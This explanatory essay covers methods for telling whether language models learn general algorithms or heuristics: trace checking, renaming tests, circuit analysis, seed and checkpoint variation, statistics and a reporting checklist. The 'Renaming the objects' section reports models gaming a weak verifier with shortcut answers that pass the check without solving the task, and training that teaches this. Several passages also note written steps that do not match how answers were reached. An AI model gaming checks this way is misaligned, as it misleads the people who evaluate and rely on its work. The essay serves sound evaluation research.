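A whole calculation is much harder to guess than a final number. On the list of ten numbers, patience sorting produces a row of records after each number: 10, then 1, then 1 9, then 1 2, and so on until 1 2 3 4 5 6. A model that guesses the final answer, 6, is very unlikely to produce all ten rows by luck. A program can recompute every row, and the first wrong one shows where the calculation went wrong. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends mechanical checks like this over judging whether a model's reasoning sounds plausible.

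In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) combined step checking with a test on larger problems. They used iGSM, a generator of school-style word problems that records which quantities each solution needs. Their checker checks that every quantity is defined before it is used, that each step uses the right inputs, that the arithmetic is correct, and that the solution ends with the quantity in the question. They trained transformers with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23.

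| Written steps in training | Right answers, up to 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Slightly shuffled (10%) | 99.9% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| Taken from other problems | 81.7% | 16.5% | 17.4% |

Within the training range, the model trained on correct steps almost always gave valid steps with its right answers. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of its right answers came with invalid steps, and it gave both a right answer and valid steps on only about 40% of those problems. More than half of these invalid solutions had correct grammar and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities, an error that a simple arithmetic check would have missed.

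Some of the rejected solutions may have been sound. In the paper's example, the number of salivary glands in each manatee is defined as equal to the number of manatees in each marsh. Using one in place of the other is mathematically correct, but the checker rejects it. The checker also does not check which operation combines two quantities, so it can accept a solution that adds where it should multiply.

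The other two rows of the table show why the steps a model writes may not be the ones that produced its answer. The model trained on steps from other problems never wrote a valid solution, yet it answered nearly every problem with up to four operations correctly, so it must have worked out those answers in some other way. On larger problems it scored about as well as always answering zero, which is right about 15% of the time. The model trained on shuffled steps never wrote a valid solution either, but it answered as accurately as the first model, even on the largest problems. Invalid steps are therefore weak evidence that a model has no sound procedure, as Puduppully and colleagues acknowledge.

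Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) found a similar separation in mazes in *Beyond Semantics*, an earlier study that shares two authors with this one. They trained models with 500 million parameters to write out a search before giving a path through a 30 × 30 grid. The models often found a correct path after an invalid search. Reinforcement learning made more of the paths correct, but it did not consistently make the searches more valid and sometimes made them less so. Measuring only the paths could have made this look like better searching.

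A researcher can test whether an answer depends on the written steps by changing one and letting the model continue. Suppose someone replaces the last row of the patience sort with 1 2 3 4 5. If the model still answers 6, it did not simply count the entries in that row. It may have noticed the mistake or already had the answer.

If the steps pass, the model is very unlikely to have succeeded through a lucky guess at the final answer. The check doesn't establish that the model used those steps, or that it would write valid ones for other problems. It mainly requires a format that a program can read and a record of what each step should contain. Without such a record, simpler checks can still find some errors. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes four, which test whether the equations are true, whether a solution uses the numbers in the question, whether it calculates what the question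 asks for, and whether each step builds on known values. They would catch an error such as 48 − 3 = 44, but a solution could pass all four and still combine the right numbers in the wrong way.

### Renaming the objects

An algorithm for finding a pattern should not depend on what the objects are called. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) built a test on this principle in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. Each task describes some trains and their cars, and labels each train as eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". An ordinary automatic check accepts any rule that gives the right labels for those trains, including a list such as "train0 is eastbound, train3 is eastbound".

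The researchers checked each answer on the original task and then on a copy in which every train and car had a new name but the same properties. The rule about red cars still works on the copy, while the list fails because train0 no longer exists. They called an answer a shortcut if it passed on the original and failed on the copy. Some shortcuts were plain lists, and others looked like general rules but named particular cars.

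The test used 1,000 tasks, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. The table covers the models the researchers classify as trained with RLVR.

| Model | Correct rules, hardest level | Shortcuts, hardest level | Shortcuts, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
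| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| Olmo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Olmo-3 7B | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The other eight models, which include GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models, produced no shortcuts. (The paper's text gives 84 instead of 83 for GPT-5 mini at high effort.)

The second check changes the ranking of the models. On the hardest tasks, the ordinary check alone would have passed about 77% of GPT-5 nano's answers and about 50% of GPT-5's, although GPT-5 found far more real rules.

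Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, but their counts only partly support this. Almost three-quarters of the shortcuts came from GPT-5 nano, two of the RLVR-trained Olmo models produced none, and the researchers had to presume how the closed models were trained. Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the ordinary check and the other with the check on renamed tasks. The first copy's scores on the two checks separated after about 250 steps and ended about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale, while the second copy's scores stayed together. The experiment shows that a weak check can lead a model to learn shortcuts, but with one run of each kind, it can't show how often this happens.

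Passing the renaming test rules out answers that depend on the objects' names, but not a wrong rule about their properties. If every eastbound train in a task has both a red car and exactly three cars, a rule based on either property passes, though one or both rules may fail on new trains.

The equivalent test for the subsequence puzzle replaces the numbers with others in the same relative order, for example by adding 100 to each. The correct answer stays the same, but so do the answers of the longest-rise rule, the greedy rule and the length-only baseline. Renaming would therefore miss all three heuristics, which the ten-number list exposes.

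Renaming takes very little work when the model's output is a rule, because the researcher only has to run the checker again. When the output is a number, the model also has to solve the renamed problem, and it may fail for reasons other than lacking a general rule. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites findings that models good at ordinary addition did poorly when unfamiliar symbols replaced the digits. Those models may have lacked a general rule for adding, or had one they could apply only to familiar digits.

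### Evidence from inside the model

The tests so far use only what a model writes. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) instead traced how four language models produced answers to short problems such as 226 − 68. The main experiments, on Llama3-8B, kept all numbers and answers between 0 and 1,000 so that each was a single token.

The researchers replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem and measured how the answer changed. This identified a circuit, a small set of components that had most of the effect on the answer. They then replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average. The circuit alone retained 96% of the model's support for the right answer, measured by the score the model gives the correct token. The 96% is not an accuracy, because they used only problems the model had already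 solved.

Within the circuit, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough for each operation. Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns, such as a subtraction with a result between 150 and 180, an even number, or a number within a given range. A program matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of answers that fit its pattern, and the model gives the answer with the highest total score. In a simplified example, if one neuron raises the scores of results from 150 to 180, another raises those ending in 8, and a third raises those below 165, only 158 is raised by all three.

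To test whether the model depended on these neurons, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all those that matched one pattern. Accuracy on problems with that pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it usually fell less on other problems. Switching off neurons for several patterns that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy much more. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training checkpoint the researchers examined.

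Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" and not an algorithm. The evidence that the neurons behind these heuristics matter is strong, but only for small numbers. They did not test longer inputs, so they can't show whether the same mechanism contributes to longer sums. They also chose the categories of pattern themselves, and they note that models with a separate token for each digit might work differently.

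Later studies found more structure. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identified separate groups of neurons for different digit positions in a range of models, including some that write several digits as one token. *Addition in Four Movements* described addition in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct as a series of stages, with information about carries appearing as the calculation passes through the layers. However, *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) compared how Gemma-2-2b adds numbers of different lengths, up to nine digits, and concluded that the model had not learned general rules. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still described a unified explanation as an open problem.

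These findings conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that favours results ending in 8 responds to a simple pattern, but it also helps calculate the units digit. Whether it belongs to a heuristic or an algorithm depends on what the rest of the model does with its output.

Internal evidence can rule out a proposed explanation if removing the components that explanation relies on doesn't change the model's behaviour. It can also show what a model relies on for the inputs tested, as in the experiment that redirected a model's attention. It doesn't show what happens on other inputs unless researchers repeat the work at each length. This evidence is harder to get than the results of the other tests, because it requires a detailed analysis of each task and access to the model's internal activity, which most commercial models don't allow.

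### Whether enough heuristics make an algorithm

One objection to this approach is that the distinction between an algorithm and a heuristic may disappear as heuristics accumulate. If a model learns enough rules to make no mistakes, it seems arbitrary to deny that it has an algorithm.

The objection is correct in one sense for problems of limited size. A set of rules that covers every pair of numbers up to 1,000 computes their sums perfectly. Extending the five-column rule to 20 columns makes it correct for all numbers of up to 20 digits, and as the number of columns grows without limit, the rule becomes ordinary addition. But any particular model checks a fixed number of columns and fails when a carry has to travel further, so it still uses a heuristic rather than the algorithm.

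The number of rules can also grow too fast. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes models as learning shortcuts from a few input digits to one digit of the answer, starting with the simplest. In multiplication, the models soon learned the first and last digits but had trouble with the middle ones, which depend on more of the input. Covering every combination of 10 input digits with a separate rule would take 10 billion rules, and longer numbers would need more.

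An algorithm can also consist of simple rules. School addition needs only 200, one for each combination of two digits and an incoming carry of 0 or 1. For example, 7 and 5 with no incoming carry give a 2 and a carry of 1. These rules work for numbers of any length because the method applies the same rules in every column and passes the carry to the next.

A model with many pattern-matching neurons may therefore or may not have an algorithm. A better test is whether it reuses the same components at new positions. If the neurons that handle 7 + 5 in the units also handle it in the hundreds, and in columns beyond the training length, they could be part of an algorithm. Switching them off should then cause errors in every column where the model adds 7 and 5. If each position has its own neurons, the model has no rule for a position it was never trained on.

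## What a study must report

A score on longer problems can have many explanations, and readers can narrow them down only if a study gives enough detail about its data, training runs and scoring. The table lists ten items to report and the mistake each one prevents.

| What to report | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| The exact training and test sizes | Taking interpolation for extrapolation |
| Accuracy at every size | Missing a collapse that an average hides |
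| The number of test problems at every size | Taking chance variation for a real change |
| How common each answer is, and the score of the length-only baseline | Crediting a model for answers it could guess from the size |
| The base model's score with the same prompt and token budget | Crediting training for something the model could already do |
| The share of outputs that the token budget cut off | Taking a shortage of tokens for a wrong procedure |
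| Both answer accuracy and sequence accuracy | Taking a right number for a right solution |
| Accuracy on discriminating instances | Taking a heuristic that suits random problems for an algorithm |
| The score of every training run, including failed ones | Presenting a lucky run as typical |
| How the researchers chose the final model and its settings | Taking a choice guided by the test problems for generalisation |

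The number of problems at each size can differ from what the design suggests. Alam and Rastogi drew each list's length at random from 5 to 16, but kept only lists with a single best selection. About 37% of random five-number lists pass this filter, compared with only 23% of ten-number lists, so short lists are more common and count for more in an average.

A test set can also have too few problems of each size. Spiegel and colleagues do not state how many long problems AttentionSpan has per task, but most of its scores are consistent with a total of 496. If 496 string reversals were spread evenly over the 40 lengths from 11 to 50 characters, there would be about 12 per length. A model with a true accuracy of 50% would get at most 4 or at least 8 out of 12 right at nearly two in five of those lengths, so a graph of accuracy by length would show rises and falls that are due only to chance.

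Yang recommends comparing a trained model with its base model using a token budget at least as large as the one used in training. Leaving out unfinished answers creates a new bias, because a model that finishes more often also finishes harder problems, which lower its accuracy among finished answers. Four of the training methods Yang studied started from base models that often ran out of tokens. On physics problems, greater reliability added an average of 0.2 percentage points to these methods' scores when unfinished answers were left out, but 2.1 points when Yang measured reliability only on problems that both the trained and base models usually finished.

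### Differences between training runs

Training starts from random weights and usually goes through the problems in random order. Researchers control both with seeds, numbers that fix the random choices. Two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds can produce models that behave very differently on long inputs.

Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, trained transformers on sums of 1 to 40 digits and tested them on sums of up to 100 digits. The best of ten runs scored above 98% at 100 digits. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. All ten reached near-zero training loss and perfect scores at the training lengths, but their scores on longer sums varied widely. When the researchers analysed errors on 100-digit sums, they had to set aside two runs with almost no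 correct answers.

Another experiment combined three sets of starting weights with five data orders. Scores varied with the data order even when the starting weights were the same, although some sets of starting weights scored well with almost any order.

Zhou, Alon and colleagues state that their curves show the best of ten runs. If each run has a 30% chance of success, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten will succeed, so a graph of the best run would look much the same whether most runs succeed or most fail. Their main result is therefore good evidence that this kind of model can learn to add 100-digit numbers, but not that it usually does.

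In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models of various sizes on a similar addition task, with hundreds of seeds. They trained on sums of up to 35 digits and tested on 40. At many model sizes, the runs split into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, and an average describes neither. If half the runs score 95% and half score 5%, the average is 50%, but no run scores near that. With that split, a study with three runs would also have a one-in-four chance of getting only successes or only failures.

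They therefore reported the share of runs that scored above 20% and the average score of those runs. Both mostly rose gradually as the models grew, while the most common score jumped suddenly. With the seed held fixed, scores jumped suddenly for some seeds and rose steadily for others. A researcher with one run per size could easily mistake such a jump for the point at which models become able to do the task. However, models with one layer failed on the longer sums whatever their width, so there was a real minimum.

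The two groups also appeared when Zhao and colleagues measured error on a continuous scale, so they were not just a result of marking each answer right or wrong. To look for a similar effect in a pretrained language model, they reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with 80 different seeds and trained it further on news text and multiple-choice questions. When multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the mix, one group of runs scored close to zero and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. This test did not involve length, and resetting layers is only a substitute for repeating the whole training. The result gives some reason to expect large differences between runs when researchers fine-tune language models, but it does not show how large they would be in a length test.

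Gatmiry and colleagues could steer which of the two sorting procedures a model learned by changing the scale of the starting weights in each layer. An average over runs in which models learned different procedures mixes the results of both.

Variation between runs can be a study's main result. *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization* (2026) compares a recurrent network with a version that adds an attention mechanism, using seven seeds for each. Both averaged above 98% on inputs of length 40. At length 80, the original network averaged 69.2% with a standard deviation of 22.4 points, and the modified one averaged 70.8% with a standard deviation of 8.3 points. The change made the results more consistent but barely raised the average. If the scores followed a bell curve, comparing one run of each version would show a gap of more than 20 points about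 two times in five, and either version could have the higher score.

A study should give the score of each run at each size and the number of runs it started. If researchers sort runs into successes and failures, they should say what counted as a success and preferably decide this in advance. Leaving failed runs out of an average is reasonable when the question is what a successful run learns, as long as the study reports how many failed.

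### Choosing the checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. Researchers usually save many and must choose which to report. The choice matters because accuracy on long inputs can rise and fall from one checkpoint to the next, as in *Extrapolation by Association*, even after accuracy on short inputs has settled.

When researchers choose the checkpoint that does best on the long test problems, they use those problems as training information. The model is never trained on them directly, but they determine which weights the study reports. The reported score will also tend to be too high. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 60%, and a researcher tests each on 100 fresh problems. The best of the 20 scores will be about 69% on average. The same problem arises when researchers use long test problems to choose the learning rate or other settings.

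Choosing a model by its score on short problems avoids this but can miss the best model. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, found a clear case in COGS, a task in which a model translates English sentences into logical formulas. COGS tests generalisation to new combinations of words and structures, as well as to longer sentences. The original COGS study reported 35% accuracy on its generalisation test. It used early stopping, which ends training when the model's score on problems like those in training stops improving. Any reasonable model soon gets close to 100% on such problems, so training ended while performance on the generalisation test was still improving. When Csordás and colleagues switched off early stopping in the original code, accuracy on that test rose to 65%. Further changes to the model and its training raised it to 81%.

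They also compared three ways of scaling the numbers that represent words and positions. All three versions scored 100% on problems like those in training, but between 62% and 80% on the generalisation test, so accuracy on the easier problems could not be used to choose between them. On two of the tasks, loss and accuracy on the generalisation test both rose during training, so choosing the model with the lowest loss would have meant choosing one with lower accuracy.

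Csordás and colleagues propose a separate validation set for generalisation that is easier than the final test. In a length test, a researcher could train on sums of 1 to 40 digits, choose the checkpoint on sums of 41 to 60 digits, and report accuracy on sums of 61 to 100. Sizes 41 to 60 then no longer count as unseen, and the ratio of the largest test size to the largest size that influenced the model falls from 2.5 to 1.7. A simpler alternative is to fix the number of training steps in advance and report the final checkpoint, even if an earlier one was better.

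The Countdown study shows how much the choice of checkpoint can affect a comparison. Park and colleagues reported the final checkpoint for the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models, but for the 7-billion-parameter model they reported the checkpoint just before the training reward began to fall. This rule is fair because it does not use the test problems, but they applied it to only one model size. On puzzles with five numbers, the largest model's pass@32 was 75% at the chosen checkpoint and 61% at the final one, while both smaller models scored 68%. The largest model therefore comes first or last depending on the checkpoint. Readers can see this because the study's appendix gives both figures.

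### When a difference could be chance

On the longest increasing subsequence puzzle, the model that Alam and Rastogi trained with the answer-only reward got 58% of the final numbers right by majority vote, and the one trained with the exact-sequence reward got 63%. The test set had 428 lists, and a different set of 428 would have given slightly different scores. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For an accuracy of p on n problems, it is

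√(p(1 − p) / n).

The standard errors are 2.39 percentage points for the first score and 2.33 for the second. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be √(2.39² + 2.33²), or 3.34 points, so the 5-point gap is about 1.5 standard errors. Two equally accurate models would differ by at least that much about 13% of the time, so this is weak evidence that one is better. The prefix reward's score of 70% is 3.7 standard errors above the answer-only score, a gap that would hardly ever arise from chance in the choice of lists.

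The scores are not independent, however, because both models answered the same 428 lists. Some lists are easier than others, and both models will tend to get those right. A paired comparison takes this into account by using only the lists on which exactly one of the two models was right. If the better model alone solved b lists and the other alone solved c, the gap in standard errors is approximately

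(b − c) / √(b + c).

A gap of 5 points means that b is about 21 larger than c. If the models' successes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 205 lists, for example with b = 113 and c = 92, and the gap would again be about 1.5 standard errors. But if they disagreed on only 61 lists, with b = 41 and c = 20, the same gap would be 2.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one that large less than 1% of the time. Readers cannot do this calculation from the two percentages, so a study would have to publish b and c, or the result for every list.

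Neither calculation covers differences between training runs. Even a paired comparison can only show that two particular trained models differ. To show that one reward works better than the other, researchers would have to train several models with each reward and compare the gap between the two groups with the variation within each group.

### Three studies compared with the list

| Item | Spiegel and colleagues (AttentionSpan) | Park and colleagues (Countdown) | Alam and Rastogi (scheduling and subsequences) |
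|---|---|---|---|
| Training and test sizes | Yes | Yes | Only the overall range, 5–16 |
| Accuracy at every size | Only in the attention experiment | Yes | No |
| Problems per size | No | Yes: 180, 960, 5,580 and 3,494 for sizes 3 to 6 | Only totals: 462 and 428 |
| Answer distribution and baseline | No | Estimate for random guessing at sizes 3 and 4 | No |
| Base model's score | No, but scores for models trained from scratch | Yes | Yes, but one trained model had a larger token budget |
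| Share of outputs cut off | No | No | No |
| Answer and sequence accuracy | Whole outputs and single tokens | Whole expressions | Both |
| Discriminating instances | No | No, but results for each pattern | No |
| All training runs | No number of runs | Three per model, minus unstable ones; one per model at size 6 | No number of runs |
| Choice of checkpoint and settings | One pass through the data; accuracy on long problems guided the settings | Different rules for different model sizes | Fixed length of training; no mention of selection |

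None of the three studies reports how many outputs the token budget cut off. This matters most for the two that use reinforcement learning. Park and colleagues mention that their base models tended to guess one expression after another until they ran out of tokens, but they don't say how often.

How serious a reporting gap is depends on the conclusion being drawn. When choosing their training settings, Spiegel and colleagues looked at accuracy on long string reversal and addition problems. This would tend to raise the scores on long problems, but most were still low, so the finding that models fail on longer inputs holds. Not reporting the number of runs is a bigger weakness when comparing models. On long sums, Qwen2.5 scored 44.8% and Llama 3.2 scored 1.6%, but differences that large can also occur between runs of a single model. The missing baseline matters only for the flip-flop task,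 where a guess would be right about half the time.

The Countdown study is the most complete of the three, but two of its figures could mislead readers. Its appendix gives scores at size 6 with a variation of "± 0.00", which could suggest that the runs agreed perfectly, but each model was run only once at that size, so variation wasn't measured. Park and colleagues also estimate that ten random guesses per response would succeed about 10% of the time for three numbers and 5% for four. The first estimate is about right if only one of the 108 possible expressions is correct, since ten guesses would then succeed about 9% of the time. But four numbers have 2,304 possible expressions, so with one correct expression ten guesses would succeed only about 0.4% of the time. It would take about a dozen correct expressions in a typical puzzle to reach 5%. This doesn't affect the main result, because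 the trained models got more than 80% of their attempts at four-number puzzles right.

Alam and Rastogi's most important omissions are the held-out sizes and the length-only baseline, because their main question is whether the gains came from heuristics. They did repeat the answer-only experiment with a second base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and found a similar pattern on both puzzles, which makes it less likely that the pattern came from one unusual run.

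### An example

The following paragraph describes an invented study and covers all ten items.

> *The results in this example are invented.* The researchers trained an open language model by RLVR to find longest increasing subsequences in lists of 5 to 10 numbers. They chose a checkpoint for each run by its sequence accuracy on lists of 11 and 12 numbers, then tested it once on 500 new lists at each size from 13 to 16. Three of the five runs learned the task. Their average sequence accuracy was 84%, 81%, 77% and 74% at the four sizes, and their answer accuracy was 86%, 84%, 80% and 78%. Early in training, the other two runs stopped writing out their reasoning, and they never got more than 3% of the sequences right. With the same prompt and the same limit of 8,192 tokens, the base model's sequence accuracy was 6% at size 13 and 2% at size 16. The limit cut off 9% of the base model's outputs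 and less than 1% of the trained models'. The length-only baseline, which always gives the most common answer for each size, was right for 39–44% of the lists. On 500 further lists of 16 numbers, chosen so that the greedy rule and the longest-rise rule both give wrong answers, the three successful runs had an average sequence accuracy of 72%. These results rule out the baseline and both heuristics as explanations for the successful runs. The models may still use some other heuristic, and the study did not test lists of more than 16 numbers.
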